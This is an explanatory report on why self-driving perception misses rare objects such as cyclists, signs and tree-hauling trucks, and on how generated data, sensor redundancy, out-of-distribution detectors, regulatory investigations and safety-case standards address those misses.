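| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.659 | 0.733 | 0.670 | 0.936 | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.662 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0% |
| Real side views, plus Waymo's rare events | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.958 | 0.736 | 5.6% |
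| Generated side views, plus Waymo's rare events | 0.699 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 0.950 | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Randomly chosen drives alone account for 85% of the rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The fairer baseline is the score with those drives included, 0.716. Generated data adds 0.032 to that, while real side views add 0.048. The gain from generated data comes entirely from complex intersections, and the score fell slightly for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones.

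The test is also smaller than it seems. Liu and colleagues report 53 events with two runs each, but the published collision rates don't fit 53 events or 106 runs. The rates and averages fit 18 cases: eight complex intersections, six uncommon vehicles, two cyclists and two work zones. A multiple of 18, such as 36 runs, would also fit. With 18 independent cases, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. On that count, the model trained on ordinary drives had two collisions, so the difference between its 11.1% collision rate and 0% could easily be chance. Two cyclist cases are far too few to show whether generated views help with cyclists.

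The comparison between real and generated side views is more informative because both use the same recordings. The averages differ by only 0.016, so the generated views were nearly as useful as the real ones on this test. This is encouraging for developers with single-camera footage. The result does not show that the generated views are accurate, because the model also received the real front view and may have relied mostly on that.

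### Generating an object that hardly anyone has filmed

A generator can also create the rare object itself. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied trucks that carry large trees. From behind, branches cover almost the whole truck, so it barely looks like a vehicle. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

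The researchers started with a video generator trained on ordinary driving and adapted it using the few clips they had of tree-hauling trucks. Half of the training examples showed these trucks and half showed ordinary traffic, so that the generator could still produce other scenes. They trained only a small set of added parameters. They then used the adapted generator to make 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in different scenes. Because the researchers specify where each object goes, the clips come with labels.

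| Detector's training data | Detection rate for tree-hauling trucks | Average precision on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

This is a very large gain from 1% more data, with no measurable loss on ordinary objects. The detector found one of 99 labelled truck boxes before the addition and 69 afterwards. But the same truck is labelled again in each frame, so a single truck in a ten-second clip at ten frames a second could supply all 99 boxes. If the test footage comes from the same small stock of clips, it shows at most four encounters.

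Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the test clips are separate from the clips they used to adapt the generator. If the same truck appears in both, the detector may have learned to recognise that truck rather than tree-hauling trucks in general. They also do not compare the generated clips with a simpler remedy, such as training the detector repeatedly on the few real clips. A developer who wants to copy the method should run that comparison and test the detector on a truck that was not used to adapt the generator.

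Generated labels can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had an AI model check whether crops from their general-purpose generator's videos showed the requested objects. It found the right type of object in 90.6% of the crops, compared with 95.4% for real video, and the requested appearance in 62.7% of cases, compared with 87.0%. The AI model makes mistakes too, as its scores on real video show, but the gap suggests that some boxes in the generated data contain no such object or one that looks wrong. If a box labelled "cyclist" contains only blurred background, training on it teaches the detector to report cyclists that aren't there.

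The detector test used stored data, so it doesn't show how a car would respond to the truck. OpenLongTail measures driving, but not whether the model detected anything. Neither provides evidence from a public road.

### Will more data and larger models be enough?

Some developers expect rare failures to shrink as datasets and models grow, without a separate effort for each kind. They can cite scaling laws, formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computation increases. Waymo researchers reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that forecasting improves as a power law of the computation used in training, and that larger models also drive better in closed-loop simulation. Their model forecasts the paths of road users that the system has already detected, so the result does not show whether scaling reduces missed cyclists. *Preliminary Investigation into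 Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found a power law, using about 4 million examples of human driving. But it also found that adding a small amount of data from rare scenarios greatly improved driving in those scenarios.

The opposing view is that average performance can improve while performance on rare cases does not, especially if the distribution of cases has a heavy tail. Suppose, as a simple model, that the miss rate for any kind of encounter halves each time the number of training examples of that kind grows tenfold. A rare kind that makes up one encounter in 10,000 then has a miss rate about 16 times that of a very common kind. Collecting ten times as much data of every kind halves both rates, so scale helps with the rare kind too. But collecting ten times as many examples of the rare kind alone also halves its miss rate, and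 enlarges the dataset by only about 0.1%.

Under this model, training on one kind of example does not improve performance on another. That assumption is too pessimistic, which is why general-purpose models are promising. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP, which had broad initial training, was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate on rare classes of sign than overall, compared with 8.8 points for ResNet50. The randomly chosen drives in OpenLongTail also raised the scores for every rare category, although the gains may have come mainly from the model adapting to the simulator's cameras and roads.

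Other results that separate rare from common cases support targeted collection. In Waymo's rare-example study, a detector trained with human labels for all the data scored 90.0 on ordinary vehicles and 60.2 on long ones. With human labels for only 10% of the data and automatic labels for the rest, it scored about as well on ordinary vehicles but only 43.6 on long ones. The extra human labels helped with rare vehicles, as the scale argument predicts, but the score on ordinary vehicles alone would not have shown this. The researchers matched that improvement with human labels for about 16% of the data, because they chose the last 6% for rarity.

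The tree-hauling truck is a more extreme case. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips performed reasonably well on ordinary objects but almost always missed this one. If four clips turn up in 200,000 hours of driving, collecting 500 would take 25 million hours. At 25 miles an hour, that is 625 million miles, more than twice Waymo's driverless total by mid-2026. Collecting more driving data is therefore a slow way to fix the problem on its own, unless a general-purpose model has already learned what such trucks look like from other pictures.

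The two approaches can work together, because a larger general model may need fewer examples of each rare kind, which would reduce the work of targeted collection. But the evidence doesn't support dropping the separate tests for rare cases. In both the truck and long-vehicle studies, scores on common cases were almost no help in predicting scores on rare ones.

### When retraining breaks something that worked

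Adding examples can make a model worse at cases it used to handle, which engineers call a regression. The same parameters process every scene, so a change that helps with one can affect the others. Training on stop signs held by road workers, for instance, may make a detector worse at rejecting billboards. New data also changes the mix of scenes in the training set. If 90% of 20,000 existing clips show daytime driving and engineers add 20,000 night-driving clips, the daytime share falls to 45%.

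In OpenLongTail, Liu and colleagues added Waymo's rare events to the generated data. The scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones rose, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The average stayed at 0.748, so it did not reflect these changes. The scores for complex intersections also fell when the researchers used real side views, which suggests that the video generator did not cause the drop. They attribute it to a mismatch between the datasets. NVIDIA's rare events include 671 cases in which cones or closures override the usual lanes, and 62 in which a worker or police officer directs traffic. Waymo's include 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Chance could also explain some of the drop, because the test had only about eight intersections and there was only one extra collision.

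A regression set makes such changes visible. It is a fixed collection of encounters, including every past failure that the team has corrected, and a sample of ordinary driving, which engineers keep out of the training data and run on each new model. They should compare the results encounter by encounter. Here are invented results for 1,000 encounters:

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
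| Old model detects | 955 | 15 |
| Old model misses | 19 | 11 |

The new model raises the detection rate from 97.0% to 97.4%. It detects 19 encounters that the old model missed, but misses 15 that the old model detected. If 12 of those 15 are cyclists at night, and the 19 are mostly parking signs, the team should not release the new model.

Some changes of this kind happen by chance, because training starts from random numbers. To find out how many, engineers can retrain the old model on the old data from a different starting point and count the detections it loses. If that also produces about 15 new misses, scattered over unrelated situations, the new data probably isn't the cause. The misses still matter if the team plans to release the model that has them.

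If the new data made another case worse, the team can restore the old proportions, add more examples of the case that got worse, or give the new case less weight. Each fix requires retraining the model and rerunning the whole regression set. Engineers use the set to check whether old failures have returned, but they still need fresh encounters to estimate the miss rate on the road.

A set of recorded images tests only whether the model still detects the same objects, but a change in detection can also cause errors in later stages. If a new model detects cyclists half a second earlier but with less certain positions, a planner tuned to the old model may brake unnecessarily. A detection test also would not have caught the change in prediction behind Waymo's school-bus recall. To catch such problems, engineers have to run the complete system in closed-loop simulation and check what the car does.

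## What catches a miss: other sensors, maps and self-monitoring

Retraining never removes every miss, so a driving system also needs safeguards for when its camera software fails to recognise something. Another sensor may register the obstacle, or a stored map may already list the sign. The software may also detect an unfamiliar object or a poor camera view and slow the car. With driver assistance, the human driver is the last safeguard, but a driverless car has to slow or stop by itself, with at most some advice from remote staff.

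### Registering an obstacle without naming it

Lidar and radar can detect an obstacle without identifying it. If laser pulses reflect off something a metre above the road, the planner can brake for it whether it is a cargo bike or a sofa. In Tempe, however, early radar detection didn't help because the software had to classify the woman before it could predict her path.

Lidar software can also lose an obstacle that the sensor recorded. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an ordinary lidar network labelling an armchair on a road as part of the road, because it had to assign every point to a class it knew. They trained a network to flag such objects by artificially raising patches of road in the lidar scans and labelling the bumps as unfamiliar. On a test set of real road hazards, it reached an average precision of 61.31,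 more than ten times the previous best. Because earlier methods scored so low, a developer can't assume that a lidar network will flag whatever the camera misses. A simpler rule that brakes for any solid object above the road surface would catch the armchair, but it might also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

Neither sensor is much help with signs, because neither can read them.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

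Suppose the camera misses 1 cyclist in 1,000, the lidar misses 1 in 100, and the car brakes if either sensor detects the cyclist. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the same cyclist in 1 of every 100,000 encounters (1/1,000 × 1/100).

Now suppose that thick fog blinds both sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. This common cause adds 10 misses per 100,000 encounters, which brings the total to about 11. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

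| Situation | Missed cyclists per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 |
| With fog that blinds both sensors | 11 |
| The same, with a lidar that misses only 1 in 1,000 outside fog | 10.1 |
| The same, with the original lidar and half as much driving in fog | 6 |
| The same, with all the fog and a radar that misses 1 in 10 but works in fog | 1.1 |

A lidar ten times as good prevents only 8% of the misses, while a mediocre radar that fails for different reasons prevents 90%.

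Engineers can look for a common cause by checking what share of the cyclists missed by the camera were also missed by the lidar. If the failures were independent, that share would be 1%. In the fog example it is 10%, because the camera misses about 110 cyclists per 100,000 encounters and the lidar misses 11 of those 110. Finding 100 camera misses would take about 91,000 encounters, far fewer than are needed to measure precisely how often both sensors miss the same cyclist. Someone has to find those camera misses without relying on either sensor's detections, for example by reviewing raw recordings.

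The calculation also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the car brakes only when camera and lidar agree, it misses about 1.1% of cyclists, eleven times as many as with the camera alone. Developers may still want some agreement, because a car that brakes when either sensor detects something also brakes for each sensor's false alarms.

A backup that uses the same sensor as the main system helps little in glare or fog. In September 2026, Tesla began rolling out a feature that can activate its driver assistance when a collision is imminent and automatic braking may not be enough. The feature uses the same vision software as the rest of the system, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026). It may help a distracted driver, but if glare hides an obstacle from the cameras, the feature has no other way to detect it.

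Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) adds that this emergency manoeuvre works only on highways below 85 miles an hour, on roads that aren't slippery, and with no pedestrians or cyclists detected. If the cameras miss a cyclist on the shoulder, the last condition won't stop the software from steering towards her.

### Maps

A stored map has different weaknesses from a camera. Snow on a stop sign does not affect the map, so a car that has worked out its position can stop at a sign it can't see. The map can't help the car detect cyclists, though, and it lists only what was there at its last update. If a sign is missing from the map, the car depends on its cameras to detect it, and if the map lists a sign that has since gone, the car may stop needlessly. Heavy snow could also hide the kerbs and markings that the car uses to find its position.

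Temporary signs can cause the map and the camera to fail together. Suppose 1% of stop signs are temporary and missing from the map. The camera software misses 1 in 1,000 permanent signs but 1 in 20 temporary ones, because workers hold them or stand them in unusual places. Across all signs, it misses about 1.5 in 1,000. An engineer who multiplied this rate by the 1% of signs missing from the map would expect both to miss about 1 sign in 67,000. The real rate is 1 in 2,000, because the signs missing from the map are the ones the camera is worst at recognising.

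Some rules also change during the day. A map can store the boundaries of a school zone, but the car may need a clock or its cameras to tell whether the lower limit is in force. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and the document gives no technical cause.

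### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Software can also flag parts of an image that don't resemble anything in its training data. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the image into small squares and compares each one with 19 familiar classes, such as road or car. For each class, it calculates how strongly a network assigns the square to that class and how far the square's features are from the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes. It then finds the share of familiar squares in that class that fit as badly or worse. The score is 1 minus the highest of these shares. If the highest share is 2%, the square scores 0.98 and probably shows something new.

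Researchers usually report a detector's false-positive rate, the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags, at a setting that finds 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. de Martino and colleagues tested two versions on Lost and Found, a set of 1,203 images of small obstacles on roads.

| Version of the image network | False positives, road and pavement only | False positives, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.81% | 70.49% |
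| DINOv3 | 14.61% | 62.11% |

The usual test ignores everything outside the road and pavement, such as buildings, trees and sky. When the researchers counted the whole image, the better detector flagged most of the ordinary pixels. A car could apply the detector only to the road, but other software would have to find the road first, and an error in that step could hide the obstacle.

Even 1.81% is hard to translate into driving. If the road fills a third of an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the detector wrongly flags about 12,700 pixels per image on average. These are easy to filter out if they are scattered, but in one clump they would form a false obstacle about 110 pixels wide. A developer needs to know how many needless braking events the false detections cause per mile, and the pixel rate doesn't measure that.

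Speed is also a limit. On a small computer suited to vehicles, the original program processed about four images a second, so a car doing 50 kilometres an hour would travel more than 3 metres between results. de Martino and colleagues raised this to as many as 75 images a second, but they measured speed on images about 640 pixels wide and the accuracy in the table on images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 30 pixels wide in the larger image shrinks to about 9 in the smaller one, which is narrower than one of the squares. The program may therefore not achieve the high speed and the low false-positive rate at the same time.

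Results on other driving images vary just as much. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.06% on a benchmark of small road obstacles, compared with 10.36% for a method that flags whatever the network is least confident about. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images, the detectors compared in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) have false-positive rates from 2.11% to 61.55%, the highest from a detector that needs no additional training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 28.89% for another method without retraining and 11.83% for RbA, which is retrained. RbA has a rate of 4.92% in the first RoadAnomaly comparison, perhaps because the two papers list different versions of it.

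These tests mostly leave out the cases that matter for missed cyclists and signs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five established benchmarks, which focus on animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. A detector could do well on all five and still treat a recumbent cyclist as ordinary background.

### What needless stops cost

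Unfamiliar obstacles are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose they block the lane once every 100,000 miles, and the detector finds 95% of them but raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. If the car stops at every alarm, it averages 100 needless stops and about one useful stop per 100,000 miles.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of error. If hitting an obstacle injures someone one time in ten, the detector prevents about 0.095 injuries per 100,000 miles. If a needless stop injures someone one time in 10,000, the detector's needless stops cause 0.01 injuries over the same distance, far fewer than it prevents. On a fast road with close traffic behind, a needless stop might injure someone one time in 500. The detector would then cause 0.2 injuries, more than it prevents.

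Tesla's driver assistance has had frequent false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 25,900 reports, with duplicates removed, of cars from model years 2021 and 2022 braking for no visible reason. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. The agency closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring action, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect. Driverless cars have nobody at the pedals to override needless braking, so the lack of identified collisions may not carry over to them.

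Slowing down is usually less disruptive than stopping. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 100 metres from 95 kilometres an hour, within 30 metres from 49, and within 15 metres from 33. If fog cuts the distance at which the system can detect a cyclist from 30 metres to 15, the car should slow from 49 to 33 kilometres an hour. This works only if the system notices that its detection range has shrunk. On a motorway, a car that slows far below the speed of surrounding traffic becomes a hazard to the drivers behind, who can't see well either.

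Once a driverless car has slowed or stopped, it can send pictures to remote staff, who can identify what is ahead. This would rarely help at full speed, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres while it waits ten seconds for an answer. Staff can also give the wrong answer, as they did for the school bus in Austin. They can't correct a miss if the software detects no uncertainty about the scene and so never requests help.

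False alarms also take up the staff's time. At one false alarm every 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles would generate about 2,000 needless queries a week if it covered that distance weekly. Fog over a whole city would bring many of them at once. If 500 cars each ask a question every ten minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds, answering them takes 25 agents working continuously. An operator with only enough agents for a clear day will then leave cars waiting in the road.

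### When the cameras can't see

A degraded-vision monitor estimates whether glare, fog or dirt is preventing the cameras from working properly. This is difficult with cameras alone, because the software may detect nothing ahead whether the road is empty or fog is hiding a stopped truck. A second sensor helps by registering an object the cameras should have detected. A map can help too. If the cameras normally detect mapped signs at 80 metres but detected the last five only at 30, visibility has probably dropped.

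Tesla's driver assistance relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead. The company began removing radar in mid-2021 and developed a monitor to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By the time the evaluation closed, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal.

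The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

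On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains the decision. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one, and is examining six further incidents that may be related.

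NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the agency asks for the evidence needed to judge the monitor. Its 24 requests include:

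- how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control
- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the monitor's training and test data contain, and how often the monitor is right and wrong
- which changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections
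- why an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

That document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but NHTSA does not describe the document's contents in its letter. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

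Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) lists the engineering analysis with no outcome, and no recall or public reply from Tesla appears to have followed.

The monitor matters because the driver is the backup, and conditions that impair the cameras can also impair the driver. Fog hides the road from both. Low sun dazzles both, and many drivers respond by putting on sunglasses. According to Digital Trends' account of Tesla's owner's manual, the cabin camera's driver monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore weaken the cameras, the driver's view and the check on the driver's attention at the same time. An alert just before impact is also too late, because at 65 miles an hour a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels about 73 metres before braking.

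An alert to the driver is no safeguard in a driverless car. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, relaying a report by Electrek, says that Tesla's guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the conditions in which the car operates. EA26002 covers only the supervised system, so its findings don't automatically apply to the Cybercab. But if a driverless car's self-monitoring detected a problem late, no one could take over, and the car would have to slow down or pull over in time by itself.

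### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and brains. He said of dropping radar that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. On this view, a second sensor that often reports nonexistent obstacles makes the combined system worse. This can happen if the software combines the sensors badly.

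Tesla also cites the size of its fleet. In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, the company claimed that its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that this lets its system react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, compared with the roughly 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo's driverless cars were adding in spring 2026. A fleet of that size can find rare objects much faster, but more recordings can't restore detail that glare has removed from an image. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. The agency has asked for the test results.

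Waymo argues that each kind of sensor covers weaknesses of the others, with radar working in fog and lidar measuring distance accurately. A Jalopnik writer asks why a developer would not use technology that perceives the road better than people do. Fog and dust scatter laser light, so low visibility affects lidar more than radar, although the writer claims it has little effect on either.

Musk has reportedly conceded part of this argument. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, says he admitted in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of his current view.

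Crash statistics don't settle the dispute. Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with its supervised system on, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Attentive drivers prevented some crashes while the system was on, so the first figure doesn't measure how the cameras would do alone. Both groups are Teslas, so the comparison can't show what radar or lidar would add.

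Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer crashes that injure cyclists than Waymo would expect from human drivers. But they also have detailed maps, remote staff and a restricted ODD, so the sensors may explain only part of the difference. More sensors would not have corrected the planning fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

The records of unexpected braking bear more directly on Musk's claim about radar, and they partly support each side. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. If radar had mainly added noise, removing it should have reduced false braking. The timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused the problem, because Tesla was also changing its software and publicity prompted complaints. But reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 after software updates, without a return to radar, so better camera software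 may have solved much of the problem.

The crashes in glare, fog and dust are the strongest evidence against relying on cameras alone, because they happened in conditions where cameras lose information. But they don't establish how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Engineers could test this by recording camera and radar data from cars driven in such conditions, then replaying the recordings with and without the radar and comparing the misses and false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons it made between versions or configurations, including its tests in poor visibility before and after 2021.

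## What safety-case standards ask for before deployment

Before a developer removes the human driver, it has to show, usually in a safety case, that the training data, test results and backup systems together make the car safe enough. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

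Several standards describe what a safety case for a self-driving car should contain. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The standards let developers decide how many missed signs or cyclists are acceptable.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the system recognises stop signs at night in time to stop". Evidence is a record that someone can inspect, such as test results in which the system recognised 990 of 1,000 signs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to establish that the test signs resemble those in the operational design domain (ODD), that none of them appeared in the training data, and that a 99% recognition rate is high enough.

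Accurate evidence can still fail to support a claim. A score of 99.71% on the German sign benchmark GTSRB doesn't show that a car reads signs reliably, because the test images are daytime crops with a sign in the middle. A reviewer can notice such a gap if the developer has to write down the argument.

A claim about a whole car is too broad for any one test, so developers split it into sub-claims. Sometimes every sub-claim must hold. For example, a car stops at a sign only if it recognises the sign and then brakes. If the car can learn of the sign from either its camera or its map, it misses the sign only when both fail, but developers then have to show how often that happens.

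### Harm with and without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a car missing a stop sign because a memory chip in its camera failed. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could control it. Hazards with higher ratings need more rigorous design and testing.

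The strictest ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. The standard has no equivalent target for how often a trained model may miss a sign. Its software rules also assume that engineers write down what a program should do and then write code that does it. Reviewers cannot check how a trained network recognizes a stop sign the way they would check code that limits braking, because no line of code defines the sign.

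A car can also miss a sign when every part works as designed, for example because low sun overexposes the image. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this kind of hazard. It distinguishes performance problems, such as a camera's inability to handle glare, from gaps in the specification. Uber's software in Tempe had such a gap because its designers did not consider jaywalkers.

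A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the driving system. Low sun is a triggering condition when it overexposes the camera image and the car drives past a stop sign. This causes harm only if someone is crossing. The developer can reduce the risk at several points in this sequence, for instance with a better camera, a map that lists the sign, or a lower speed in low sun.

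ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a car's decisions, so a developer who follows it has to consider wrong answers like the one Waymo's agent gave about the school bus in Austin.

#### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO (2022) divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
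| Known | A clean stop sign in daylight | A stop sign in low sun, which the camera often misses |
| Unknown | A new design of bus shelter next to the sign, which makes no difference to detection | A new sign coating that overexposes the image at night, which the fleet has not yet met |

Developers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or by excluding scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with varied test drives, simulations and incident reports, and address any they find in the same way.

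Nobody can show that the unknown hazardous area is empty, but statistics can indicate its size. The missing mass is the probability that the next encounter is of a kind not seen before, and it covers both the hazardous and the safe unknown areas. If the missing mass is 1.2% and the detector misses a tenth of these new encounters, unknown hazards cause 1,200 misses per million encounters.

ISO 21448 requires the developer to set a criterion for acceptable risk and a way to show that the vehicle meets it, such as test-driving a set distance. The standard gives no universal figure for the criterion or the distance.

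### Data for AI components

ISO 26262 has no specific requirements for training data, and ISO 21448 covers machine learning mainly in an annex. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. It gives developers principles for building a safety argument for their own product, rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for such requirements.

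ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as a safety-related product with its own life cycle. Developers work out how flaws in the data could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, then write dataset requirements that prevent or limit those flaws. They design and build the dataset, check it against the requirements, and maintain it while the system is in use. They must be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. If the dataset must include stop signs in fog, a developer should therefore be able to say which safety requirement would be at risk without them.

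Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies this to a camera that detects road signs in Britain. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI. It uses four properties of data:

| Property | Requirement | How the team meets or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera, and all signs are ones found on UK roads | Uses a different camera with the same resolution and similar performance, and removes German signs that don't apply in Britain |
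| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trains the people who label the images and checks random samples |
| Balance | Every UK sign has an equal number of examples | Combines rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed restriction signs |
| Completeness | The data includes every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

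The team in the example uses about 52,000 images from Germany, with 43 classes of sign. Removing the signs that Britain doesn't use still leaves the dataset without some British signs. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but Germans drive on the right, so their signs are usually on the opposite side of the road from British ones. A detector that has learned where signs usually stand might score British signs lower.

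The numbers of images and classes also match GTSRB, though Hawkins doesn't name the dataset. If it is GTSRB, its cropped images would be poor training data for a detector that has to find signs in a whole street scene.

Completeness is difficult to achieve with so few images. Hawkins lists four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Excluding impossible combinations lowers the number, but one image of each is hardly enough to learn from, and Hawkins doesn't specify how many would be. The list, which he calls simplified, also leaves out snow, and its heaviest level of obstruction hides only half the sign.

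A missed stop sign is much more dangerous than a missed parking sign, so a developer may want more examples of stop signs in difficult conditions rather than equal numbers for every class. It is reasonable to combine the wildlife warnings into one class if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but not to combine stop signs with give-way signs, which require different responses.

#### Independent tests and remaining gaps

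In Hawkins's example, the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class to compare candidate models. People who were not involved in development then create a separate dataset to verify the chosen model. They add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations of conditions that are difficult for people or earlier systems, such as fog with low light and a partly hidden sign.

Having separate teams collect the training and test images prevents developers from tuning the model to the final test. But if both teams film the same junctions, the model may still recognise the places. Adding difficult images to the test also makes its miss rate differ from the miss rate on the road, unless engineers weight each condition by how often it occurs there.

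The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* similarly advises using test data that has sufficient coverage and does not overlap with the training data. It also advises collecting evidence for every defined operating scenario. Neither document gives a minimum number of test encounters.

When a gap remains, the team has to report it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add a backup or narrow the ODD. Hawkins's chosen model met its target score only up to a haze strength of 0.5, so he suggests that the car might be allowed to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to measure the fog, and someone would have to convert a haze strength of 0.5 into a visibility in metres. Tests in real fog would still be necessary because the haze was added to images artificially. His example aims to detect signs in fog at least as well as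 a competent driver, but he reports no tests of drivers for comparison.

#### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is free guidance from the University of York, not a standard. It gives developers a template argument for each of six stages:

1. Define what the learned component does and which safety requirements apply to it.
2. Convert these into requirements that engineers can test, such as a detection rate in rain.
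3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Install it in the complete system and test it there.

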